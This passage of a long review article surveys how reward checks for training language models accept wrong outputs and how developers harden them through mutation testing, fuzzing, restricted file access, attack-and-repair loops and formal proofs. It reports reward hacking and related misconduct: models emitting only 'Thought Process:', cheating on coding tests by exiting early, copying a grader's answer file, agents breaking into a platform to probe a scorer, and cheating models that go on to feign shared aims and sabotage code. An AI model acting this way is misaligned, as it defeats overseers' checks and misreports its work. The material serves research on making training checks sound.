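| Language models acting as judges | Accepting wrong answers | Accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematical answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones |

There are exceptions. One learned reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. The label check for the train puzzles is a simple rule, yet it accepts lists that should fail. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a check tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test or a model.

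A model can very easily exploit a judge that accepts wrong answers. In one training run, the judge tended to accept responses that began like an explanation, and eventually 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

A check's error rates on a fixed set of answers may not hold during training, because the model's answers change as it learns. One judge working without a reference answer rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. That comparison did not involve training, and hardly anyone has measured how a check's error rates change while a model trains against it.

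The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used maths tasks. Several important results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checks on agents that do long tasks, although developers increasingly train such agents.

They think the largest gap is theoretical, because there is no equivalent of the *J* analysis for errors that a model can learn to trigger. Moya and colleagues have since worked out conditions under which training raises the reward but makes answers less correct. They tested their proposed correction in simple decision problems, so it is unclear how well it would work for large models.

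### Behaviour beyond the task

A model can also bring a habit of cheating into reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from examples written by another model, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that had not seen the examples, two also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off.

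A model that learns to cheat on a check may also start to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used extra training documents or prompts to teach a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early with a code that signals success. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims, and trying to sabotage code, including the study's own code.

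Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. With the last measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends on the model learning to treat its cheating as wrong, and that a flawed reward alone may not be enough to cause it.

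The wrong programs in the leaky-tests experiment looked like honest attempts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that they therefore lack the cheating behind Anthropic's result. The experiment did not test whether the models misbehaved elsewhere.

Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the checks used in its training. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

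## Making a check harder to satisfy wrongly

When a check accepts wrong outputs, a developer can harden it, for example by adding tests, correcting the program that calculates the reward, or removing the model's access to files that reveal the answers. These measures often work, but a hardened check may also reject more correct outputs, so the developer has to measure both kinds of error.

### Mutation testing

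Mutation testing estimates how many faults a test suite would catch. A tool makes many copies of correct code, plants one small fault in each and runs the suite on all of them. The mutation score is the share of these faulty copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test.

Take a correct leap-year function with tests on 1900, 2023 and 2024.

| Planted fault | A year that exposes it | Do the tests catch it? |
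|---|---|---|
| Accepts every year divisible by 4 | 1900 | Yes |
| Always answers "false" | 2024 | Yes |
| Never accepts a century year | 2000 | No |
| Tests for divisibility by 2 instead of 4 | 2022 | No |
| Tests for divisibility by 16 instead of 400 | None | No test could |

The last change has no effect, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. Testers leave out such equivalent mutants when they can identify them, so the score here is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent. A test on 2000 would raise it to 75 per cent and another on 2022 to 100, but the score would still cover only these four faults.

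Code coverage, a more common measure, is the share of the code that the tests run. If the leap-year function fits on one line, a single test gives 100 per cent line coverage. Deleting every assertion would leave the coverage unchanged, but the mutation score would fall to zero because nothing would check the answers. Coverage is still useful for finding code that no test runs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites a study which found that, after controlling for suite size, coverage was not strongly correlated with the ability to detect faults. It also cites evidence that suites which catch more mutants tend to catch more real faults.

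### Planting faults in the check

Developers can use the same method to test a check. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) applied it to the reward function of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. An agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state and its replies contain the required text.

Chen wrote eight tests for this reward function. Some have known answers. An agent that does nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. Others test for stability, for example that calculating the reward doesn't change the database and that the order in which runs are scored doesn't affect the verdicts. Chen then planted 21 faults in each of three settings: the shop, the airline and a small artificial example. In 57 of these 63 cases, the fault demonstrably changed the function's behaviour, and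 the tests caught 54 of the 57. The three misses all involved a reward function that hides its own errors, so the test for error handling had no error to detect and reported "not applicable" instead of a failure.

The tests also detect a real fault that had distorted Chen's earlier results. To work out the right final state, the reward function resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, which never reads the database again. Chen's software scored each run later, when the database held the reference solution's result, so even an agent that had done nothing passed that part of the check. After Chen corrected the scores of 4,320 runs, overall success fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. The fault had raised some agents' scores more than others', and the top-scoring agent dropped to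 third of four.

Chen could not apply the method to a second benchmark because of how its framework works. The detection rate also covers only the faults Chen thought to plant.

A developer can instead plant faults in a correct answer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 40 programs that grade scientific results. A tool spoiled each reference answer in known ways, for example by scaling its numbers or shuffling its rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong answers. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to tables with other results missing. Language models told to cheat had not exploited any of the five, perhaps because they looked for shortcuts rather than merely inaccurate answers.

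### Adding generated tests

Developers who know that a test suite is weak can have a language model write more tests. Each test needs a valid input and the right expected output, and models often get the output wrong. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had two small models write tests for 114 programming-competition problems. On inputs where three accepted programs gave the same answer, one model's expected outputs matched that answer 28 per cent of the time, and the other's 50 per cent.

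A common remedy is to generate more test inputs, run each through one accepted program, and record its output as correct. This fails when an input breaks the problem's rules. Suppose the rules guarantee that every list contains at least one number, but a generated test uses an empty list. The accepted program may print 0 while another program crashes. The other program then fails the test, although it was never required to handle an empty list.

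Tests on which accepted programs disagreed accounted for most of an apparent improvement in the study. When the researchers altered the models' inputs to create new tests, the share of wrong programs caught seemed to rise by about 12 percentage points. When they kept only the tests on which the other accepted programs agreed, the gain was about 2 points. Two reviewers judged about 94 per cent of the disputed inputs to be invalid. Comparing against one more accepted program would have revealed most of the inflation, so this safeguard takes little extra work wherever several correct programs exist.

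Like some of SWE-bench's original tests, generated tests can reject correct solutions that differ from the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Its developers inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the original fix, and revised or removed those tests. The strengthened suites then rejected 20 per cent of the AI-written fixes that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). This count alone doesn't show how many of the rejected fixes were wrong.

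*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, a more targeted method that generates tests on which a passing fix behaves differently from the developers' own. A difference is a reason to look more closely at the fix, but two correct fixes can also behave differently.

### Rajan's audit

Rajan used a similar comparison to audit 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the beginning of the original fix, and asked it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the original fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch gave a different result. The audit also used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write such patches.

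| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks, counting only cases described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the original fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The result depends heavily on the attacker, so a single "hackability rate" for a benchmark means little. The right-hand column gives the more cautious estimate, because a patch that differs from the original only in other cases may be a valid alternative.

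An earlier version of the paper reported 28.6 per cent for Sonnet 4. But on three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the only passing patches were the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the original fix, 31 per cent of its passing "exploits" reproduced it, perhaps because fixing a small bug is the easiest way to pass the tests.

Rajan then had a model write tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the original fix, 65 (61.9 per cent) rejected it. Some had simple bugs, such as importing code from the wrong place, and others checked for the opposite of the behaviour described in the software's documentation. Such tests may also reject the exploits, so a developer who measured only false acceptances would count them as improvements, even though they had replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

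A good repair test must pass on the correct fix and fail on the exploit. Rajan at first relied on a language model to judge whether each test blocked its exploit, and the earlier version of the paper reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired for a few dollars. But when Rajan ran the tests, 30 of the 61 favourable verdicts that could be checked this way turned out to be wrong. In the run that allowed a clean comparison, the model rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

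The method worked much better when Rajan ran every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public set of training data. But a test that accepts one correct fix may still reject others, as the 53 SWE-ABS tasks show.

Models also submit wrong fixes much less often than a deliberate attacker can produce them. In a sample of 873 passing patches from the same training data, a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent wrong. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, an attacker got a wrong patch accepted on 8 per cent of tasks, but reviewers confirmed only 0.9 per cent of the leading models' passing patches as wrong. The DeepSWE figures are probably too low, because reviewers left many cases undecided and no person labelled any of them.

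Weak tests seem to have only a modest effect on benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap reflects how easy the hackable tasks were to pass by any means.

Tests can also remain weak after extensive work by engineers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a project that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended and then criticised. To guard against false rejections, the engineers released a repair only after a new solution, written without seeing the tests, had passed them. According to Rajan, the work took 404 engineer-hours. Rajan's attacker still got a wrong patch accepted on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark.

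### Fuzzing a reward program

Fuzzing means running a program on many varied inputs to find those it handles badly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses it to test reward programs before training begins. The fuzzer takes a task with a known answer and generates responses that are wrong in particular ways. For example, a response may mention the right number and then give a different final answer. If the reward program accepts such a response, it has a flaw for the developer to fix.

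The researcher built reward programs with deliberate faults and hardened them step by step. The first mathematics program took the first number in a response as the answer, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Rejecting responses with contradictory answers made no difference, but reading numbers more strictly reduced the count to zero. A program for checking code wrongly accepted 55 responses in 100. This fell to 26 when the program ignored printed text and checked only the value the function returned, and to zero when hidden tests were added.

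The procedure needs only an ordinary computer. A result of zero means only that none of the generated responses passed the check. A fuzzer would have found the "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' experiment only if its designer had thought to try something like it.

The paper also tested the mathematics programs with a simple search that kept and altered whichever response templates earned the most reward. When the faulty program supplied the reward, the average reached 0.97, but a strict program would have given the same responses 0.15. When the strict program supplied the reward, both figures were 0.76. They had to match because the same program also measured correctness.

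### Restricting what an agent can reach

Agents that run commands can sometimes find the answers or alter the check. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) studied this with 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Every task had an honest solution and at least one shortcut, and the instructions mentioned neither cheating nor monitoring. In one run, OpenAI's o3 came across the grader's answer file and copied the answers. After Thaman removed the folder containing the file, o3 solved the task honestly.

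Hardening the environment reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed as many tasks as before. Restricting access is unlikely to cause false rejections, because honest solutions don't need the grader's files. But Thaman measured how often models took shortcuts without being asked to look for them, so a model trying hard to cheat might still find a way. Even models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

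### A loop of attack and repair

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the search for exploits and the repairs. They began by moving each check to a separate environment that receives only the files it needs to grade. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, then repeated three steps for up to 15 rounds:

1. **Attack.** One copy of the model reads the check's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
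2. **Repair.** Another copy studies any successful exploit and changes the check or the list of files it receives.
3. **Validation.** A reviewer looks for changes that alter the task, the new check must accept a collection of known honest solutions, and a fresh copy of the model must be able to solve the task honestly.

The researchers then had stronger models attack the results. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, with three attempts per task in each column.

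| State of the check | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks with no extra help | Attacks with a list of known exploits | Attacks with the check's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate environment and repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| The same, but without validation | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

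The loop reduced successful attacks with little effect on honest work. Without validation, the repairs blocked slightly more attacks but also caused about a fifth of honest attempts to fail. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new honest one, because the check no longer received a file that the new solution needed. The fresh attempt in the validation step exposed the problem, and the model corrected the repair.

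Repeated attacks matter because fixing one weakness in a check often leaves others. In a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor, the first attack interfered with the stored answers. After several repairs, the attacks returned correct results only when the check was likely to compare them. The attacker stopped succeeding after the fifth repair.

The loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task. It was less effective on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, where Opus 5's rate of successful cheating without extra help fell from 90.1 to 35.1 per cent and its honest success rate fell from 95.3 to 90.3 per cent. An attacker that can read the check remains a serious problem. With access to the hardened check's code, Opus 5 still cheated successfully at least once on 71.6 per cent of Terminal Bench tasks.

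### Known exploits and new ones

The Terminal Bench results show that testing a hardened check only against known exploits can make it look safer than it is. After the researchers moved the checks to separate environments, Opus 5 exploited them less often with the list of known exploits (18.3 per cent) than without it (30.1 per cent), probably because the list drew its attention to routes that no longer worked.

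Zeng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that hardening protects against new exploits, because they tested the finished checks against models that had taken no part in the hardening. Rajan ran a similar test by attacking the repaired SWE-bench Pro afresh, and the result was worse. The other evidence is weaker. Rajan's own repair tests were mostly tried only against the wrong patches they were written to block, the fuzzing study used a simple search over templates, and Thaman's models were not instructed to attack.

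None of these four studies trained a language model against a hardened check. Training would be a harder test than any of theirs, because it gives a model thousands of attempts and reinforces whatever works. In the training experiments described earlier, a stronger rubric judge and the renaming check for train puzzles both reduced exploitation, but hardened tests made no important difference in the leaky-tests experiment. Rajan also mentions Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three collections of software tasks and reports better results from training.

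### Checks that share blind spots

Developers often combine several checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two checks each accept 10 per cent of wrong outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of wrong outputs will pass both. If the second check accepts half of the wrong outputs that the first one accepts, 5 per cent will pass both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing and the figure stays at 10 per cent.

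Language models trained on similar data may misread a specification in the same way, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it appears. In Rajan's audit, models from one family did the attacking, test-writing and judging. In Zeng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol decided which attacks, including its own, counted as cheating. People can also make the same mistakes as one another. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, cited by Sion and April, independently written versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs.

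Sion and April compared two ways of making tests more independent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and wrote tests for them. A fresh copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, wrote its own tests from the specification, then added more after reading the code. GPT-5.5, from another provider, did the same. The researchers evaluated the tests using 46 planted faults.

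| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy of the same model | 95.4% |
| A model from another provider | 85.1% |

The fresh copy did better because it tested subtle interactions that the builder had implemented correctly but not tested. For each planted fault, the fresh copy caught it at least as often as GPT-5.5 did, so combining their tests would probably have added little here. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing these tests, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from using different models. The builder also never misread the specification, so the study could not measure how often two copies of a model share a misreading.

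Adding tests also makes a suite more likely to reject correct work, because one wrong test is enough to do so. Only 0.7 per cent of the fresh copy's tests were wrong, but its suites would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases, even after the researchers allowed for a bug in their own testing software. In a suite of 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong test is about 50 per cent.

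### How hidden tests wear out

Held-out tests give an unbiased estimate of a program's quality only while nobody uses their results to choose between programs. Suppose a developer has 200 programs, each of which would pass 70 per cent of all possible tests. On a hidden suite of 100 tests, their scores will vary by luck, and if they vary independently, the best score will be about 82 per cent on average. A developer who picks that program and reports its score overstates its quality by about 12 points, because its expected score on a new suite is still 70 per cent.

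Keeping the tests secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer needs only the scores. An agent that revises its program after each hidden score can gradually select in the same way. The held-out tests in *SpecBench* avoided this problem because the search for better programs used only the visible scores. If developers started choosing agents or prompts by their held-out scores, those tests would become less reliable too.

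Sion and April propose showing the builder only examples of failures, not the tests themselves. This reveals less than the full suite would, but once the builder has fixed a program to handle an example, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the program is correct.

Liang and colleagues recommend making the final choice first and then judging it with programs that played no part in the selection. When they did this in their study, an apparent gain of 12 points shrank to 2. The drop was mainly due to invalid inputs, not repeated use of the tests, so the result is only indirect evidence of how quickly hidden tests become less reliable as they are reused.

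A larger test suite loses reliability more slowly as it is reused. With 1,000 hidden tests instead of 100, the highest score among the same 200 programs would be about 74 per cent, only 4 points too high. Developers can also keep a second suite for the final measurement and replace it once its results have influenced a decision.

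## Whether a stronger check can capture the intended objective

Hardening a check brings it closer to its specification, but it can't correct a mistake in the specification, such as a leap-year rule that says only "divisible by four". A stronger check captures the intended objective only if the specification also gets closer to what the person wanted.

Let *C* be the set of outputs that a check accepts, *S* the set that meets the specification and *I* the set that meets the intended objective. A false acceptance is in *C* but not in *I*, and

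$$C\setminus I \;\subseteq\; (C\setminus S)\,\cup\,(S\setminus I)$$

A check can accept an output that breaks the specification, or one that meets the specification but still isn't what the person wanted. Accepting only programs with a valid proof that they meet the specification eliminates the first kind of error but doesn't reduce the second.

### Objectives that people can write down

The second set is empty or nearly empty for some tasks, such as sorting when only the results matter. People can also write down a compiler's objective almost completely. It must translate source code into processor instructions that do what the source code specifies.

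CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its stages preserve the program's meaning. The proofs covered its middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster. In a 2011 study, researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They found no faults in those middle stages, though they had found some in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested.

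They did find faults elsewhere. Six were in an early stage that the proofs did not cover. One of these made CompCert give the wrong answer when it compared −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor on which the proofs relied. The description left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor cannot represent. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so this did no harm. The error was in the specification, so the proofs were still valid for the processor as described.

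In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson mentions the CompCert tests and concludes that people don't seem to find bugs in verified code.

### Proofs instead of tests

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI developers should use proofs in the same way. Each benchmark task would include a formal specification, and a model would have to submit a machine-checkable proof that its program meets the specification on every input. They support the proposal with a mathematical argument, an experiment and six case studies.

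Random testing can miss rare faults. If a program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs and a tester draws *k* inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>. A program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests. Testers who choose their inputs carefully do better, but they can still overlook a case. The binary search function in Java's standard library failed on very large arrays for nearly a decade because adding two large positions produced a number too big for the integer type.

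A proof covers large arrays as well as small ones, but only if the specification models the machine's integers. If the specification uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no upper limit, somebody could write a valid proof that the faulty function is correct.

For the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote short Lean functions for two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench, that supply both tests and formal specifications. If a function passed its tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those attempts failed, the model had 50 more to prove the function incorrect.

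| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, and the model proved it correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, and the model proved it wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, but the model proved neither | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

Amrollahi and colleagues emphasise the last row, which contains most of the functions that passed the tests. But that row measures how well the models write proofs, not how often the tests accept wrong programs. No model proved a passing function wrong, and the researchers concede that most of the unproved functions are probably correct. Proofs would make a harder benchmark, and a user would have more reason to trust code that came with a proof, but the experiment gives no example of tests accepting a wrong program.

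For the case studies, the researchers wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench, with a median length of 28 lines. One bug was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that generates the derangements of a list, meaning the reorderings that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each reordering with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] because both positions differ from the sorted copy, [0, 1], even though nothing had moved. The specification requires every accepted reordering to differ from the original list in every position. The old code breaks this rule, and the corrected code satisfies it for every list.

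The researchers chose these six from about 20 attempts, and they wrote each specification after somebody had found the bug. A developer who knows about a bug can also write a test for it, and SWE-bench's tests for each task include some that fail on the old code. But the specification would also reject a different wrong fix that fails on other lists.

The derangement specification is also incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. It limits what the function may accept but doesn't require the function to accept anything, so a function that rejects every reordering satisfies the specification. If developers used this specification alone as a training reward, a model could get the full reward by writing one line of code.

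Amrollahi and colleagues discuss the objection that models could game proofs too. They reply that it is very hard to make Lean's kernel accept an invalid proof, so the main weakness is mistakes in the specification. They think specifications are easier to review than tests, because a specification states the required property in one place and has an exact meaning. They don't claim that proofs eliminate specification errors or that developers should abandon tests.

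### Regehr's case for many different checks

Regehr recommends giving agents as many checks as possible, so that they have no freedom to do any part of a job badly. Each new check removes one such freedom, and he calls removing all of them an aspiration.

Regehr's main example is Claude's C Compiler, which had passed a large standard test suite and other tests but still had 34 serious bugs that made it translate programs wrongly. He says its developers would have avoided them by including Csmith and a similar tool in the agent's testing loop. That would have been hardening in the ordinary sense, because everybody already wanted correct translations.

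The compiler also produced slow code, because nobody had given the agent a check for speed. Regehr suggests counting the instructions the compiled programs execute and giving the agent another compiler's results for comparison. He speculates that the agent would then have done much better.

Adding a speed check brings the specification closer to the intended objective, which is a good reason to think that stronger checks can close much of the gap. But Regehr thought of the speed check after he had seen the finished compiler and noticed what was wrong with it. A person has to notice that a requirement is missing and write it down before a program can enforce it.

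Regehr also lists qualities that he knows no adequate way to check, including a polished user interface and the correct use of cryptography. He concludes that code from current agents is generally unsuitable where such qualities matter.

### The step from an informal requirement

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof, rewriting it and using the result, and that nobody would do this with a long, tedious proof about a program. They also thought it impossible to verify any system large enough to do a real job. The CompCert compiler and seL4, an operating-system kernel with a complete proof, have since shown that it is possible. Small proof-checking programs have also removed most of the need for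 people to read the proofs.

They made another argument that these successes don't refute. A person's requirements for a program start out informal, while the program is formal. Somebody has to turn the requirements into a program, and that step cannot itself be formal.

Automating the comparison between a specification and the intended objective doesn't remove the need for human judgement. As with translations into Lean, a program could make the comparison only if somebody first wrote the objective down exactly, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was right. A language model can make the comparison without a complete written objective, but somebody still has to check whether its verdicts match what people meant.

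De Millo and colleagues add that a proof is valuable only if people derive the specification and the program independently. But in practice, developers change one to fit the other when the two disagree.

*Program verification* (1988), by the philosopher James Fetzer, is about a different gap, between an algorithm and a program running on a physical machine. Fetzer accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, because it is a logical structure. But he argued that a running program is not a suitable subject for proof, so verification can never guarantee how it will perform. A group of researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that he was wrong to think verification aims at an absolute guarantee. Paulson agrees that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary.

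Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told Paulson that its developers still test its speed, its unverified configurations and how it works with other software. They also test verified code, because the proof shows that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification describes the interface they intended to offer other programs.

Proofs can still be useful despite these limits. In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport says De Millo and colleagues made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, they presented a choice between ignoring verification and accepting a version of it that only its most naive supporters believed in.

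### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward with a contract. A complete contract would state what each party receives for every action in every situation, and economists have long recognised that people can seldom write one. For example, a seemingly complete contract to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

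People leave some gaps in contracts because they didn't think of a case. They leave others deliberately, because covering every case would cost too much, no court could verify what happened, or they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar reasons for gaps in rewards, and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Incomplete contracts still work because people also follow unwritten terms. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might have to pay for it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

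A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but that would protect only vases. A penalty for changing anything in the room would discourage the robot from moving the boxes. Breaking the vase can even be the right choice, for example if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients need urgently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need to consult laws and customs to fill such gaps, as the worker does.

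The comparison suits tasks like carrying boxes, where the surroundings can change in ways nobody listed. It is less convincing for sorting a list or compiling a program, where the specification can cover almost everything that matters.

### When a specification is easier to review

Certainty is impossible because somebody must always judge whether the specification captures the intended objective. This doesn't establish how often people will judge wrongly, and the remaining risk may be small if each step leaves the reviewer with less to read.

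Suppose each line a person reviews has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake that the person misses. In a 1,000-line program, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63 per cent. If a proof shows that the program meets a 30-line specification, the person can review the specification instead, and the risk falls to about 3 per cent. Formal specifications can be hard to read, but even if a missed mistake is five times as likely on each line of the specification, the risk is about 14 per cent.

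This advantage disappears if the specification is as long as the program. De Millo and colleagues say this is common in real systems and cite the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. No short statement can replace such a specification, because the objective consists of thousands of separate decisions. A proof may still help if different people write the program and the specification, because a mistake in one will usually make it disagree with the other. But reviewing the specification is still about as much work as reviewing the program.

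Sometimes the person has not yet decided what the specification should say. When the company asked for leap years in its billing program, the manager may not have considered whether customers on annual plans should pay for the extra day. She may decide only when she sees the first bills. Until then, no specification can be right or wrong about the charge, so no check can capture what she wants.

### Safe autoformalisation

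Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, describe a method for translating English rules into formulas. Instead of looking only for an exact translation, it looks for formulas that can be wrong in only one direction. A formula is sufficient if everything it accepts meets the intended objective, so it causes no false acceptances. It is necessary if it accepts everything that meets the objective, so it causes no false rejections. If *F*<sub>suf</sub> and *F*<sub>nec</sub> are the sets of outputs that the two formulas accept, then

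$$F_{\text{suf}} \subseteq I \subseteq F_{\text{nec}}$$

A company that wants to block unsafe configurations needs a sufficient formula, but someone who relies on another company to follow the rule needs a necessary formula, so that they don't assume more than the rule guarantees.

One example is a rule that an Amazon cloud service must have logging for all its "methods" (the operations it offers). A language model wrote ten formal versions of the rule. Three required at least one method, and logging for every method. Four required logging only if there were any methods, so a service with no methods would pass. A majority vote would choose the looser version, but Amazon treats a service with no logging as a violation, so the stricter version is correct.

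The method uses a solver, a program that can often decide whether one formula implies another, to order the versions from strict to loose. It starts with a strict formula *u* and checks whether a looser formula *v* would also be sufficient. If *u* is sufficient, then *v* is sufficient exactly when all the extra cases it accepts, *v* ∧ ¬*u*, meet the objective. In the example, the only extra case is a service with no methods, so a language model only has to judge whether such a service would comply with the rule.

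If the model wrongly answers no, the method keeps a stricter formula than it needs, which is inconvenient but safe. Only a wrong yes can let a violation through. The method also reports the cases where the sufficient and necessary formulas give different results, so a developer can ask the person who wrote the rule about them.

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 cloud-security rules. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. An expert judged the results for the other 20, and the researchers deployed real configurations to confirm what each rule allows.

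| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Stricter but safe | Accepts violations | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A model judges each whole formula | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| A model judges only the differences | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from giving it smaller questions.

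The researchers also examined the 30 questions that the model had answered yes. A solver could decide 23 of these, and the model was right on 22. The one mistake did not affect the final choice. However, this test treated the expert's formula as the meaning of the English rule, which Acar and Goldweber say is an assumption: "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence."

A larger study of 152 rules gave weaker results. A language model flagged 13 of the method's choices as suspect, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In 3 cases, a wrong yes had led to a formula that was too weak. In the other 10, none of the candidates was sufficient, but the software assumed without checking that the strictest ones were, so it returned formulas that were too weak. The paper counts these 10 as abstentions and reports that the method was safe on at least 149 rules. Counting them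 as failures instead, the method failed on at least 13 rules, or 9 per cent, and there may be more failures among the choices that nobody inspected.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions and flagged the suspect results, so it could have misread the rule in the same way at every stage. The method reduces how much anyone has to judge at once and shows where the rule is unclear, but a model or a person still has to judge what the rule means.

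### Working with an incomplete check

When no check captures the whole objective, a developer can give the available checks less influence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this idea from Holmström and Milgrom, who give the example of paying teachers a fixed salary so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving to raise test scores. Similarly, a designer might give a self-driving car a smaller reward for speed because cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward.

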